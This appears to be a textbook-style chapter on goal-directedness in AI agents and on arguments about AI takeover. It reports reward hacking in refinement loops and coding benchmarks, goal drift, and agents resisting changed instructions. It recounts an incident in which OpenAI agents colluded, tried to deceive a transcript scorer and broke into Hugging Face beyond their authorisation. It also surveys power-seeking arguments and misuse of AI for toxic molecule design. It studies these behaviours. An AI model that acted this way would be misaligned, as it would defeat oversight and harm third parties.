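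Being able to act clearly makes a model's choices more consequential, especially when it controls machines. A language model usually directs a robot by writing commands that other software turns into movement, so from the model's side, using a robot arm can be much like using a booking site. But a robot arm can crush someone's hand, which can't be reversed the way a bank transfer often can. The banks, mailboxes and patient records in these studies were all simulated, and none of the results show whether a model chooses more carefully when its commands will move something heavy near a person.

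## What changes when a model runs continuously?

Most of the agents in those studies stopped after handling one request. If a developer leaves an agent running for days, its behaviour can change a great deal even though its weights stay the same.

Suppose the rebooking program looks after a traveller for a month. The scaffold feeds the growing record back to the model at every call. If M is the model, xₜ is the prompt at call t, and eₜ is whatever arrives from outside, such as an email from an airline, then

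yₜ = M(xₜ) and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + yₜ + eₜ,

where "+" means adding text to the end. The model's own output yₜ is therefore part of what it reads next.

If the agent writes on Monday that the airline's help desk is useless, it will read this again on Thursday and may not ask for help, even if the help desk has improved. The record also shows the agent's past behaviour, and a model trained to continue text tends to continue the patterns it finds there. When the record becomes too long for the prompt, the scaffold can store notes in a separate memory for the model to look up later. Some of the outside text may come from other agents, such as a hotel's booking agent, which also read this agent's messages.

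*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the scaffold a harness. It notes that learning used to happen mainly in training but increasingly happens while a model is in use. What a system learns this way is stored as text, so deleting the text removes it.

A program, like a lamp timer, can run for years without working towards a goal. Running for a long time matters more when something in the loop favours some outputs over others.

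### How a loop can optimise a score

Suppose one model writes a job application letter. A second model, the judge, marks the letter out of 10 and names the change that would raise the mark most, and the first model makes that change. Adding concrete detail improves the letter for human readers as much as it raises the judge's mark, but the writer soon runs out of good details, so the first addition is worth 1 point, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. Grander wording always adds 0.4 points to the judge's mark but makes the letter 0.3 points worse for a human reader.

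| Draft | Change made | Judge's mark | Quality for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | More detail | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | More detail | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | Grander wording | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 5 | Grander wording | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 6 | Grander wording | 7.7 | 5.6 |

The writing model only responds to the latest comment, and never compares marks or plans ahead. But the loop raises the mark at every step, and switches methods when the first one stops working. By the definitions used here, the loop is goal-directed with respect to the mark, even though the writing model is reactive. Researchers call the result in-context reward hacking, because the mark stops reflecting what people wanted without any change to the model's weights.

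Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran a loop like this on 23 college application essays. One copy of GPT-3.5 acted as judge, marking each essay and commenting on it. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. People with a background in the humanities marked every version by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier ones. Their marks for the original essays were close to the judge's, but the judge marked the rewritten essays much higher than they did. In the last round the human marks fell, while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller and the human marks were rising again by the end.

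It is less clear that the rewrites exploited a flaw in how the judge scored essays. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave marks close to the human ones, and it should have given inflated marks too if the essays themselves were the problem. The inflated marks may have come from the conversation, in which the judge could see the writer taking up its suggestions. But that doesn't explain why the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer saw different amounts of the history, even if the judge saw more. Pan and colleagues also describe a different kind of failure in another group's experiment, where a loop that rewrote tweets to get more engagement succeeded but also made them more toxic.

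A system can over-optimise a score with an even simpler method. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Each score reflects both quality and error, and the winner among a thousand answers is more likely to have won because of a large error than the winner among three. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares selection with two other ways of optimising a score, training the weights and revising a persistent prompt. Which of the three is most vulnerable depends on where the scoring mistake lies.

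One advantage of revising a prompt is that people can read the result. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes a task in which a model links two words through a chain of common phrases and must also list possible faults in its own answer. The grader may use this list to mark links as invalid, so the researchers expected the optimised prompt to make the model stop mentioning faults.

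Later results suggest that loops cause similar problems in programming. In *COBALT* (2026), researchers gave models test cases with wrong answers and let them revise their code but not the tests. Even the latest models showed considerable in-context reward hacking, changing their code to match the wrong answers.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set coding agents 30 larger tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a whole operating system kernel. An agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, but each of them checks a single feature, such as one type of database query. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. The measure is

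gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

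Much of the gap could be ordinary failure, though Zhao and colleagues treat all of it as reward hacking. Making features work together is harder than building each one, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they were trying and failing. Some cases are harder to explain as ordinary failure, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which was a table of memorised answers to the visible tests.

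### What agents do without a task

In all of these loops, people supplied the score or the tests. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models without a task, three times each, with ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle the model wrote a note, and the scaffold immediately called it again with that note and its earlier messages. The model could also save memories and send messages to a human operator, but it could not act on the outside world.

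Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three kinds.

| Main activity | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Building a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Reflecting on its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one of the project runs, o3 first read about ant colonies, whose trails have inspired methods for finding short routes. It came up with a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, turned the idea into an algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it spent the last cycle reasoning through the code and found four bugs. In one of the self-experiments, Gemini predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead, it started by reading its own notes, and it treated the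 failed prediction as an exciting result.

Szeider describes the behaviour as spontaneous, but the models were partly instructed to take initiative. The prompt called the model an autonomous agent designed for continuous exploration and told it "you must proactively choose what to explore", so doing nothing would have gone against the instructions. The scaffold also restarted the model every time it finished, and in the Gemini run the operator encouraged the model to set its own goals. The models did choose the subjects, and their choices differed by model. Szeider ran most of the models with very little randomness, which may account for some of the consistency between runs of the same model. However, Grok 4 had the lowest randomness setting and still produced one run of each kind.

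The o3 run is better evidence of how a goal can last than of how one begins. The model chose a subject early and was still working on it in the tenth cycle, because each cycle began with the notes from the one before. The goal wasn't in the user's request or, as far as anyone can tell, in the weights. If someone had deleted the notes halfway through, the next cycle might well have started on something else, but Szeider didn't test this.

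### How well agents keep to a goal

Notes and records can also pull an agent away from a goal that someone assigned to it, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and stocks that served one goal worked against the other. As the agent traded through the simulated quarters, it received news articles and emails that favoured the goal it had not been given, such as complaints from clients unhappy with the fund's direction. None contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

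The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure.

If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Negative results counted as zero.

All four models drifted from their goals to some degree. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. The scores fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal. With a suitable scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

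Some of this drift may have been reasonable. A human fund manager whose clients kept complaining would probably wonder whether the original instructions still reflected what the firm wanted, and the big effect of a firmer prompt suggests that the models were partly unsure how seriously to take theirs. The results of another test are harder to explain this way. The instructions told the agent to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to the other, and then to switch back. The longer the agents spent on the temporary goal, the worse they were at leaving it. Arike and colleagues found that as the record got longer, the agents became more likely to continue the patterns already in it, and that this tendency correlated with drift.

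Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured the state of the portfolio at each step, so an agent that recovered could get back to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget.

When the agent has invested everything, drift is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps of pressure, every newer model stayed at or very near zero, and only GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, drifted.

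The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run for 30 steps and gave its record to a newer model, which continued for another 10. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their goal when they started from scratch, mostly continued to drift from it. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered fully. Across all the handover tests in the investment firm, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

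Some of this drift could be a half-finished job rather than a deep change of goal. In the version with a temporary goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues still count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. They also tested a simulated hospital emergency department and found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

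Drift is dangerous when the assigned goal or its limits were sensible. A coding agent allowed to change only a few files may gradually start editing others. An agent that raises money for a project might come to treat money as an end in itself, which Arike and colleagues call intrinsification. Because agents can pass on their records, one that goes wrong may also cause its successors to go wrong.

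Whether drift is harmful depends on the agent's goal. In the emergency department example, the agent was assigned to see insured patients first, while patient deaths and staff requests to put the sickest first pushed it to change course. Most people would hope that it did. Menon and colleagues point out that a poor memory for goals also currently limits deception, since a model must keep to a hidden aim for a long time to deceive successfully. An agent that holds firmly to its goal might also resist correction.

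In one test that comes close to this, the researchers rewrote the agent's standing instructions after 15 steps so that they named the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. They may have missed the change, since no message pointed it out. Whatever the reason, an operator who changed the instructions this way would still have an agent pursuing the old goal.

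### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a very large number of OpenAI agents ran for days on tasks that many of them could not complete, and hundreds broke into Hugging Face. The best account of why is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning.

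OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which they did not intend. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

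OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. On July 8, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, found that it could leave messages in an internal system that other agents used, and asked for ideas. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents needed only four hours to develop a general way of producing the proof without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. Some tried to find a way to alter their own transcripts, and others ended their runs early, at the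 risk of failing, to find out how the scoring worked.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this work. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have more than one motive, and understanding or reaching the scorer was the main one for about 60 percent. Many had only a vague hope of finding something useful on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not in fact set up a check of the transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the proof they already had.

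The agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. A few held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of some private data because this would be social engineering. More often, agents noted the problem and continued. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

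The agents also made sacrifices for each other. When one agent hesitated after volunteering to risk its own task on an experiment, another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. The newcomer then organised much of the effort to deceive the scorer, so a plan could outlast the agent that began it.

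These findings have important limits. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could in principle have misled the investigators, who did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases.

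### Pursuing a goal or extending a plot

The incident fits well with Bengio's account of learned goal-seeking, in which a model given an impossible task will look for another way to get the score, and hundreds of copies will do so together if they can. The agents' focus on the scorer also resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, interpret the same events differently. They argue that the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory because it requires a system intelligent enough to handle anything the world presents, but unable to see that it is carrying out an order to an absurd extreme. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan still makes sense. A language model, they argue, is a "plot extender" that continues the story in its prompt and can't experience that story as absurd.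 They think giving it tools or a body does not change this by itself, because the model will treat each surprise as one more event in the plot. They conclude that the incidents show the limits of AI's generality, though they accept that the risks are real.

Much of the message board reads like a story that carried its characters along. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board, and agents that found it during the attack joined in very quickly. The agents also never seem to have asked whether a benchmark score was worth so much effort.

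But some agents did question the plot, or at least wrote that they did. They recognised that tasks were impossible and that the attack was out of bounds, and one refused to join. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these doubts were just more plot, since characters who struggle with their conscience are common in stories. But if any written doubt can count as plot, no transcript could show that a model had really stepped back, which makes the claim very hard to test. Their contradiction also assumes that an intelligence able to see that a plan is wrong would abandon it, whereas human fraudsters usually know they are committing fraud.

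The journalist Higgins (2026) offers a more deflationary reading in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that the agents were badly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that "cheating" and "hacking" are the wrong words. The first claim fits either of the other readings, since weak restrictions explain how the agents got out but not why they tried. The second is hard to reconcile with transcripts in which agents wrote that they were breaking the rules.

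To tell whether a model is pursuing learned goals or continuing a plot, researchers would have to change either the goals or the plot while holding the other fixed. The two explanations suggest roughly the following results.

| Change | If the model extends a plot | If training gave it a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same incentives, but make the record read like dull office work | It misbehaves less | It misbehaves about as much |
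| Convince the agents that nobody checks transcripts | The joint project continues | They submit the proof and stop |
| Give the same record to versions from before and after reinforcement learning | They behave alike | The later version cheats more |
| Erase the record and start again | The aim disappears | The aim comes back |

There is already some evidence on several of these. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more under another name, and some newer models adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. Both results support the plot reading. GPT-5.1 fits it much less well, because it returned to its assigned goal whatever the record contained. Later o3 checkpoints leaned more towards the grader, which supports the learned-goal reading.

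The incident included an accidental version of the last test. Agents had been using a message board in June, and on July 6 OpenAI replaced the system that hosted it, which erased every message. By July 8, newly started agents had set up two more boards, and the agent that created the second didn't know about the first. A disposition in the weights would explain this. The plot reading would partly explain it too, because the new agents had the same kind of impossible task, and the same opening can lead to the same story. The two explanations may also apply to different agents. The first agents to cheat had no record of others cheating, while those that arrived later read thousands of messages from agents already at work.

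Answering this properly would require experiments on the model that did most of the damage, but OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access, even for its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

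The agents got into Hugging Face's systems and shared private data with each other, and the damage would be the same even if they had been acting out a story. The cause matters more for preventing another incident. If the behaviour comes from the accumulated text, developers can shorten runs, clear records and keep agents apart. If it comes from the weights, a fresh agent will sooner or later behave the same way, and developers will have to change the training. In either case, clearing a single agent's record would not have been enough in July, because the agents had left their notes where others could find them.

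## Why do arguments about AI takeover depend on goals?

OpenAI could deactivate the model behind most of the July attack, but arguments about AI takeover concern systems that would successfully resist deactivation. Anyone who makes such an argument has to explain why a capable system would resist, and the usual answer is that it has a goal it could not achieve once switched off.

### Carlsmith's argument

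Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises. They concern AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means using models of the world to work out plans that serve the system's objectives, and then carrying those plans out.
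- Strategic awareness means that those models represent fairly accurately what the system could achieve by gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings.

The Go program AlphaGo plans towards a win, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness.

| Premise | Where goals come in |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | In the definition of agentic planning |
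| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them | Through the same definition |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | The power-seeking comes from problems with the system's objectives |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | The same |
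| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | It continues the power-seeking in premise 4 |
| 6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | Nowhere |

The probability of each premise is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of all six. Carlsmith put the first at about 65 percent and the product at about 5 percent, which he raised to over 10 percent a year later.

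The definition of agentic planning is broad. It can cover a system that only answers questions, or one that plans when given a task but has no objectives between tasks. The system also doesn't need an explicit list of objectives, as long as treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour well, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. But a language model that writes an excellent business plan does not qualify unless it chooses what to write in order to promote an objective.

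Carlsmith uses an electrical grid to explain why power-seeking matters more than other faults. In the example, an AI system is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People may die, but engineers can switch the system off. The fault would be much harder to contain if the system also blocked the engineers, or broke into other computers to improve its calculations. This power-seeking would distinguish the system from a hazard such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

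### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to want many of the same things, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A program that gets travellers to airports and a program that proves theorems have unrelated final goals, but both will achieve less if someone switches them off, and more if they have more money, more computing power and better reasoning. Both therefore have reason to stay on and to seek these advantages, even without greed or a fear of death. The theorem prover also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal to writing poems, because fewer theorems would then be proved.

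OpenAI saw a simple version of this when it trained two teams of programs to play hide and seek in a simulated room. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, because the team that controlled them usually won.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks that the case for catastrophe needs much more. He separates three claims:

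1. Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI system would pursue power even when doing so would be catastrophic for humans, but people usually defend only the claim that power would help the system achieve its goals.

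Carlsmith's partial answer is that how much power someone seeks depends on how easily they can get it. Most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system far more capable than people might find a great deal of power easy to get. However, picking up the cheque harms nobody, so to predict that an AI system would disempower humanity, we have to assume both that it has a goal and that no concern for people outweighs that goal.

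Thorstad doubts that training would produce such a system. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of what a model would do, since Cartagena and Teixeira found models that wrote refusals after making the forbidden tool calls. Carlsmith also points out that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. In Anthropic's tests, the models that chose blackmail to protect their assigned goals showed instrumental convergence on a small scale, though the setting was contrived.

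### The power-seeking theorem

Mathematicians have tried to prove that most goals favour power. The basic idea fits in a small decision tree:

- **Allow shutdown:** the program ends up off.
- **Stay on:** the program can then choose outcome A, B or C.

Suppose we know nothing about the program's goal, so every ranking of the four final outcomes is equally likely. "Off" comes top in 6 of the 24 rankings, and in the other 18 the program has to stay on to get what it ranks highest. If staying on can lead to any of n outcomes, the share of rankings that favour staying on is n/(n + 1), which is 99 percent when n is 99.

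*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. The proof starts with any assignment of rewards to states and considers every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If the futures that one action makes possible include a copy of those that another makes possible, the first action is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the second. Shutdown usually appears in such models as a single state that leads nowhere, so staying on tends to be optimal under more shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that do not choose optimally, as long as changing their goal would redirect them towards other outcomes.

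The theorem counts possible goals, but training does not pick goals at random, so the count doesn't show how likely training is to produce a particular kind of goal. Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the road and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would give him the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one.

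The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with a closed network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If our tree had nine of these, the best outcome would be one of them in 9 cases out of 12, and by the same reasoning we would predict that most agents prefer to count sheep for ever. If we reply that any sensible agent would regard all nine as much like being off, we can no longer infer what agents prefer from the number of outcomes, and we need another reason to expect them to avoid shutdown.

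"Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could be benign ones such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) argue that a model is informative about extinction only if its agent can take apart almost anything, and if people and harm are not built in as basic elements. A tree with four labelled outcomes does not meet these conditions.

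Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that they will, without relying on rewards. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If staying on gives a rational agent with an unknown goal every option it would have when off, plus others, it is more likely to stay on.

Many real choices cannot be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other three at 1/3 each, or raise one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. If it dislikes only one outcome, it should rule that one out. If it likes only one, it should raise that one, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Neither option gives the agent more power in a sense that would let us predict its choice without knowing its goal.

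Tarsney concludes that the prediction of power-seeking is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. The prediction is much less informative about agents that face many strong competitors, because seeking power is then risky. An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggest, each has absolute power over the pizza.

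### Removing one condition at a time

We can see what the goal premise contributes to the argument by removing it and keeping everything else. We can then do the same with the other conditions.

A system could have great ability, an accurate picture of the world and plenty of tools, but no preference between outcomes. It would have no reason to prefer being on to being off, so the argument gives no grounds to expect it to seek power. Tarsney excludes such systems from his proofs because an agent that values every outcome equally has, in effect, no final goals. The system would not try to prevent people from correcting it, but it could still do enormous harm through accidents or misuse, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat as a separate route to extinction.

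A system isn't free of goals just because we find no explicit goal inside it. If it produces a certain result in many different circumstances, and power would help it do so in a new one, we have some reason to expect it to seek power there, however it works internally. The same is true of a model playing a character with a goal. A few things, such as computer viruses, also spread and resist removal without planning, but they can't outwit the people trying to stop them.

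**Long horizons.** A system that cares only about the next hour has little reason to spend months gaining people's trust or gathering resources, and is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it. This makes permanent takeover much less likely but does not rule it out, because a very capable system might do irreversible damage within the hour. Carlsmith adds that people will want AI systems to run companies and long experiments, and that training on tasks with many steps may produce longer horizons anyway. Giving each agent a short horizon may also not be enough to prevent long-term plans. In July, agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to newer ones, and the plan continued.

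Goal-directedness doesn't lead to a deliberately planned takeover unless the system also has **strategic awareness**, meaning a model of the world that includes such things as its own shutdown. AlphaGo is strongly goal-directed and looks many moves ahead, but it can't plan to prevent its shutdown because its model doesn't represent being shut down. Trial and error can still teach a system without strategic awareness to seize resources, as it taught the hide-and-seek programs, but only the kinds of resources the system encounters in training. Strategic awareness would be hard to remove from a language model, because its training text describes computers, companies and how people switch machines off.

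A system cannot take over if nobody reads its output and nothing is connected to it, but it is also useless. A more realistic option is to limit what the system can do, and whether it could still take over then depends on how capable it is. Kovarik and colleagues list four ways around such limits. The system could act through people or organisations, build copies or tools that the limits don't cover, disable the mechanisms that enforce them, or do something its designers never thought of. They assume an agent with unlimited powers of optimisation and take no position on whether one could exist. Against weaker systems, limits work much as they do between people. Carlsmith points out that you can hire a contractor who cares only about money if you don't give him access to the company bank account, although this works less well if he is a good hacker.

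Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one part of agency is enough to prevent a takeover. For affordances, this is true only if all of them are removed, which would make the system useless. A system without goals could still be useful, so removing goals is the more attractive option, if developers can do it.

### A dangerous plan without an agent

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, challenges the assumption that the danger begins with the system's own goals. The post tells a story about an extremely capable text predictor that has no wants, no memory between calls and only about ten seconds' worth of human thought per call. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and it writes a short program that does the following:

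1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that would carry the idea out.
3. It runs the code.

The user reads the program and decides not to run it. If the user had run it, it might have crashed or ordered too many paperclips. One of its calls to the model might also have suggested improving the program itself, and later calls might have improved it further, until a mass of coordinated programs was pursuing paperclips at any cost. The model wrote the program because it was a good answer to the question, not because the model had this outcome as a goal.

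Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at finding effective answers, since some of the most effective answers are dangerous. On this view, an agent only carries them out. This is a good objection to the claim that the AI itself must be an agent to be dangerous. Carlsmith's definition excludes a system that only generates plans, so his argument does not cover such a system.

The user's question still supplies a goal, and the model picks a plan that it predicts will produce paperclips. The model shares this half of goal-directedness with the route planner. The other half, adjusting when circumstances change, has to come from the person or system that carries out the plan.

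Noticing and correcting failures matters a lot for long plans. If a plan has forty steps, each with a 95 percent chance of working as predicted, someone who follows it blindly will succeed about 13 percent of the time. Someone who notices each failure and can retry that step once with the same odds will succeed about 90 percent of the time. One commenter on the post similarly argued that an agent has to think while it carries out a plan as well as beforehand. Veedrac replied that the program in the story does this, because it keeps calling the model for the next action. But then the program and the model together form a goal-directed system, much like the scaffolds that developers use now.

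Some plans need little from the person who carries them out. In another of Veedrac's examples, the model only gives advice, and people use that advice to build a factory of tiny self-replicating machines. A single wrong instruction to the factory would then kill everyone. Someone with access to the factory could send it without seeing the danger, and wouldn't need to persist, because the machines spread by themselves.

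The story gives no evidence of how often a capable predictor would produce plans like these. Another commenter pointed out that many highly optimised answers are harmless, such as the length of a plank measured to the nearest atom. Veedrac agreed, but said this was because the question allows so few answers. The risk is therefore greater with open-ended requests, such as asking for the best way to get a lot of something, than with requests for a fact.

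Veedrac also accepts that a plan is easier to reject when nothing is trying to get you to accept it. An agent that wanted the user to run the program could have hidden what the program did. But this protection depends on somebody reading the plan, so a scaffold that automatically runs a model's commands removes it.

### One episode or a lasting goal

The goal-directed behaviour that these arguments require can last for a few minutes or for years, depending on the conclusion.

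| Outcome | What it requires of the AI system |
|---|---|
| An agent blackmails someone or breaks into a server to finish a task | One goal-directed episode |
| A person carries out a catastrophic plan that the system wrote | One search for an effective plan |
| A system behaves well in tests so that it can pursue a different goal once in use | A goal that lasts from testing into use |
| AI systems gather resources for months and stop people from regaining control | A lasting goal, or one that each new run takes up again |

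Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning allows for single episodes, but premise 5 is that humanity loses power permanently. If one episode killed everyone, the loss would be permanent even if the system stopped working the next day. If people survived and tried to recover, something would have to keep opposing them.

That opposition can come from a series of separate runs as well as from one system that runs continuously. In July, newly started agents soon replaced the message board that OpenAI had erased. Ending every run after an hour would prevent a slow takeover only if the next run neither started with the same goal nor found the previous run's notes.

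## Can a system without goals of its own cause great harm?

A takeover needs something that keeps working against the people who resist it, but many other disasters do not. Özkural (2014) argued in *Godseed* that a machine that only answers questions is safe, because it has no will and no goal except to give the correct answer. One of his examples was a program that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. But a user could die after eating a mushroom the program wrongly called edible, and a poisoner could use the program to find poisonous ones.

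Özkural would probably accept the point about the poisoner, since he also wrote that people should worry about those who will use robots for evil deeds. But then "the machine is not dangerous" only means that its user is to blame, which does little to help a developer decide whether to release it.

Systems without goals of their own can contribute to great harm in at least four ways. A user may have harmful aims, a text may harm whoever reads it, a forecast may change the event it forecasts, and errors or side effects may add up over millions of uses. Somebody is pursuing a goal in each case, though often an ordinary one.

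### A user with harmful aims

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a program their company normally used to look for new medicines. The program proposes molecules and scores them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, they changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

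Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a search, but not how toxic the resulting molecules are. Someone would still have to make the molecules, which takes skill and materials the program doesn't supply.

The program searched for high-scoring molecules the same way it did when designing medicines. The harmful aim came entirely from the people who changed the score.

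A user can ask a language model for help in ordinary words. How much this helps a novice seems to depend on whether the work is done at a computer or in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

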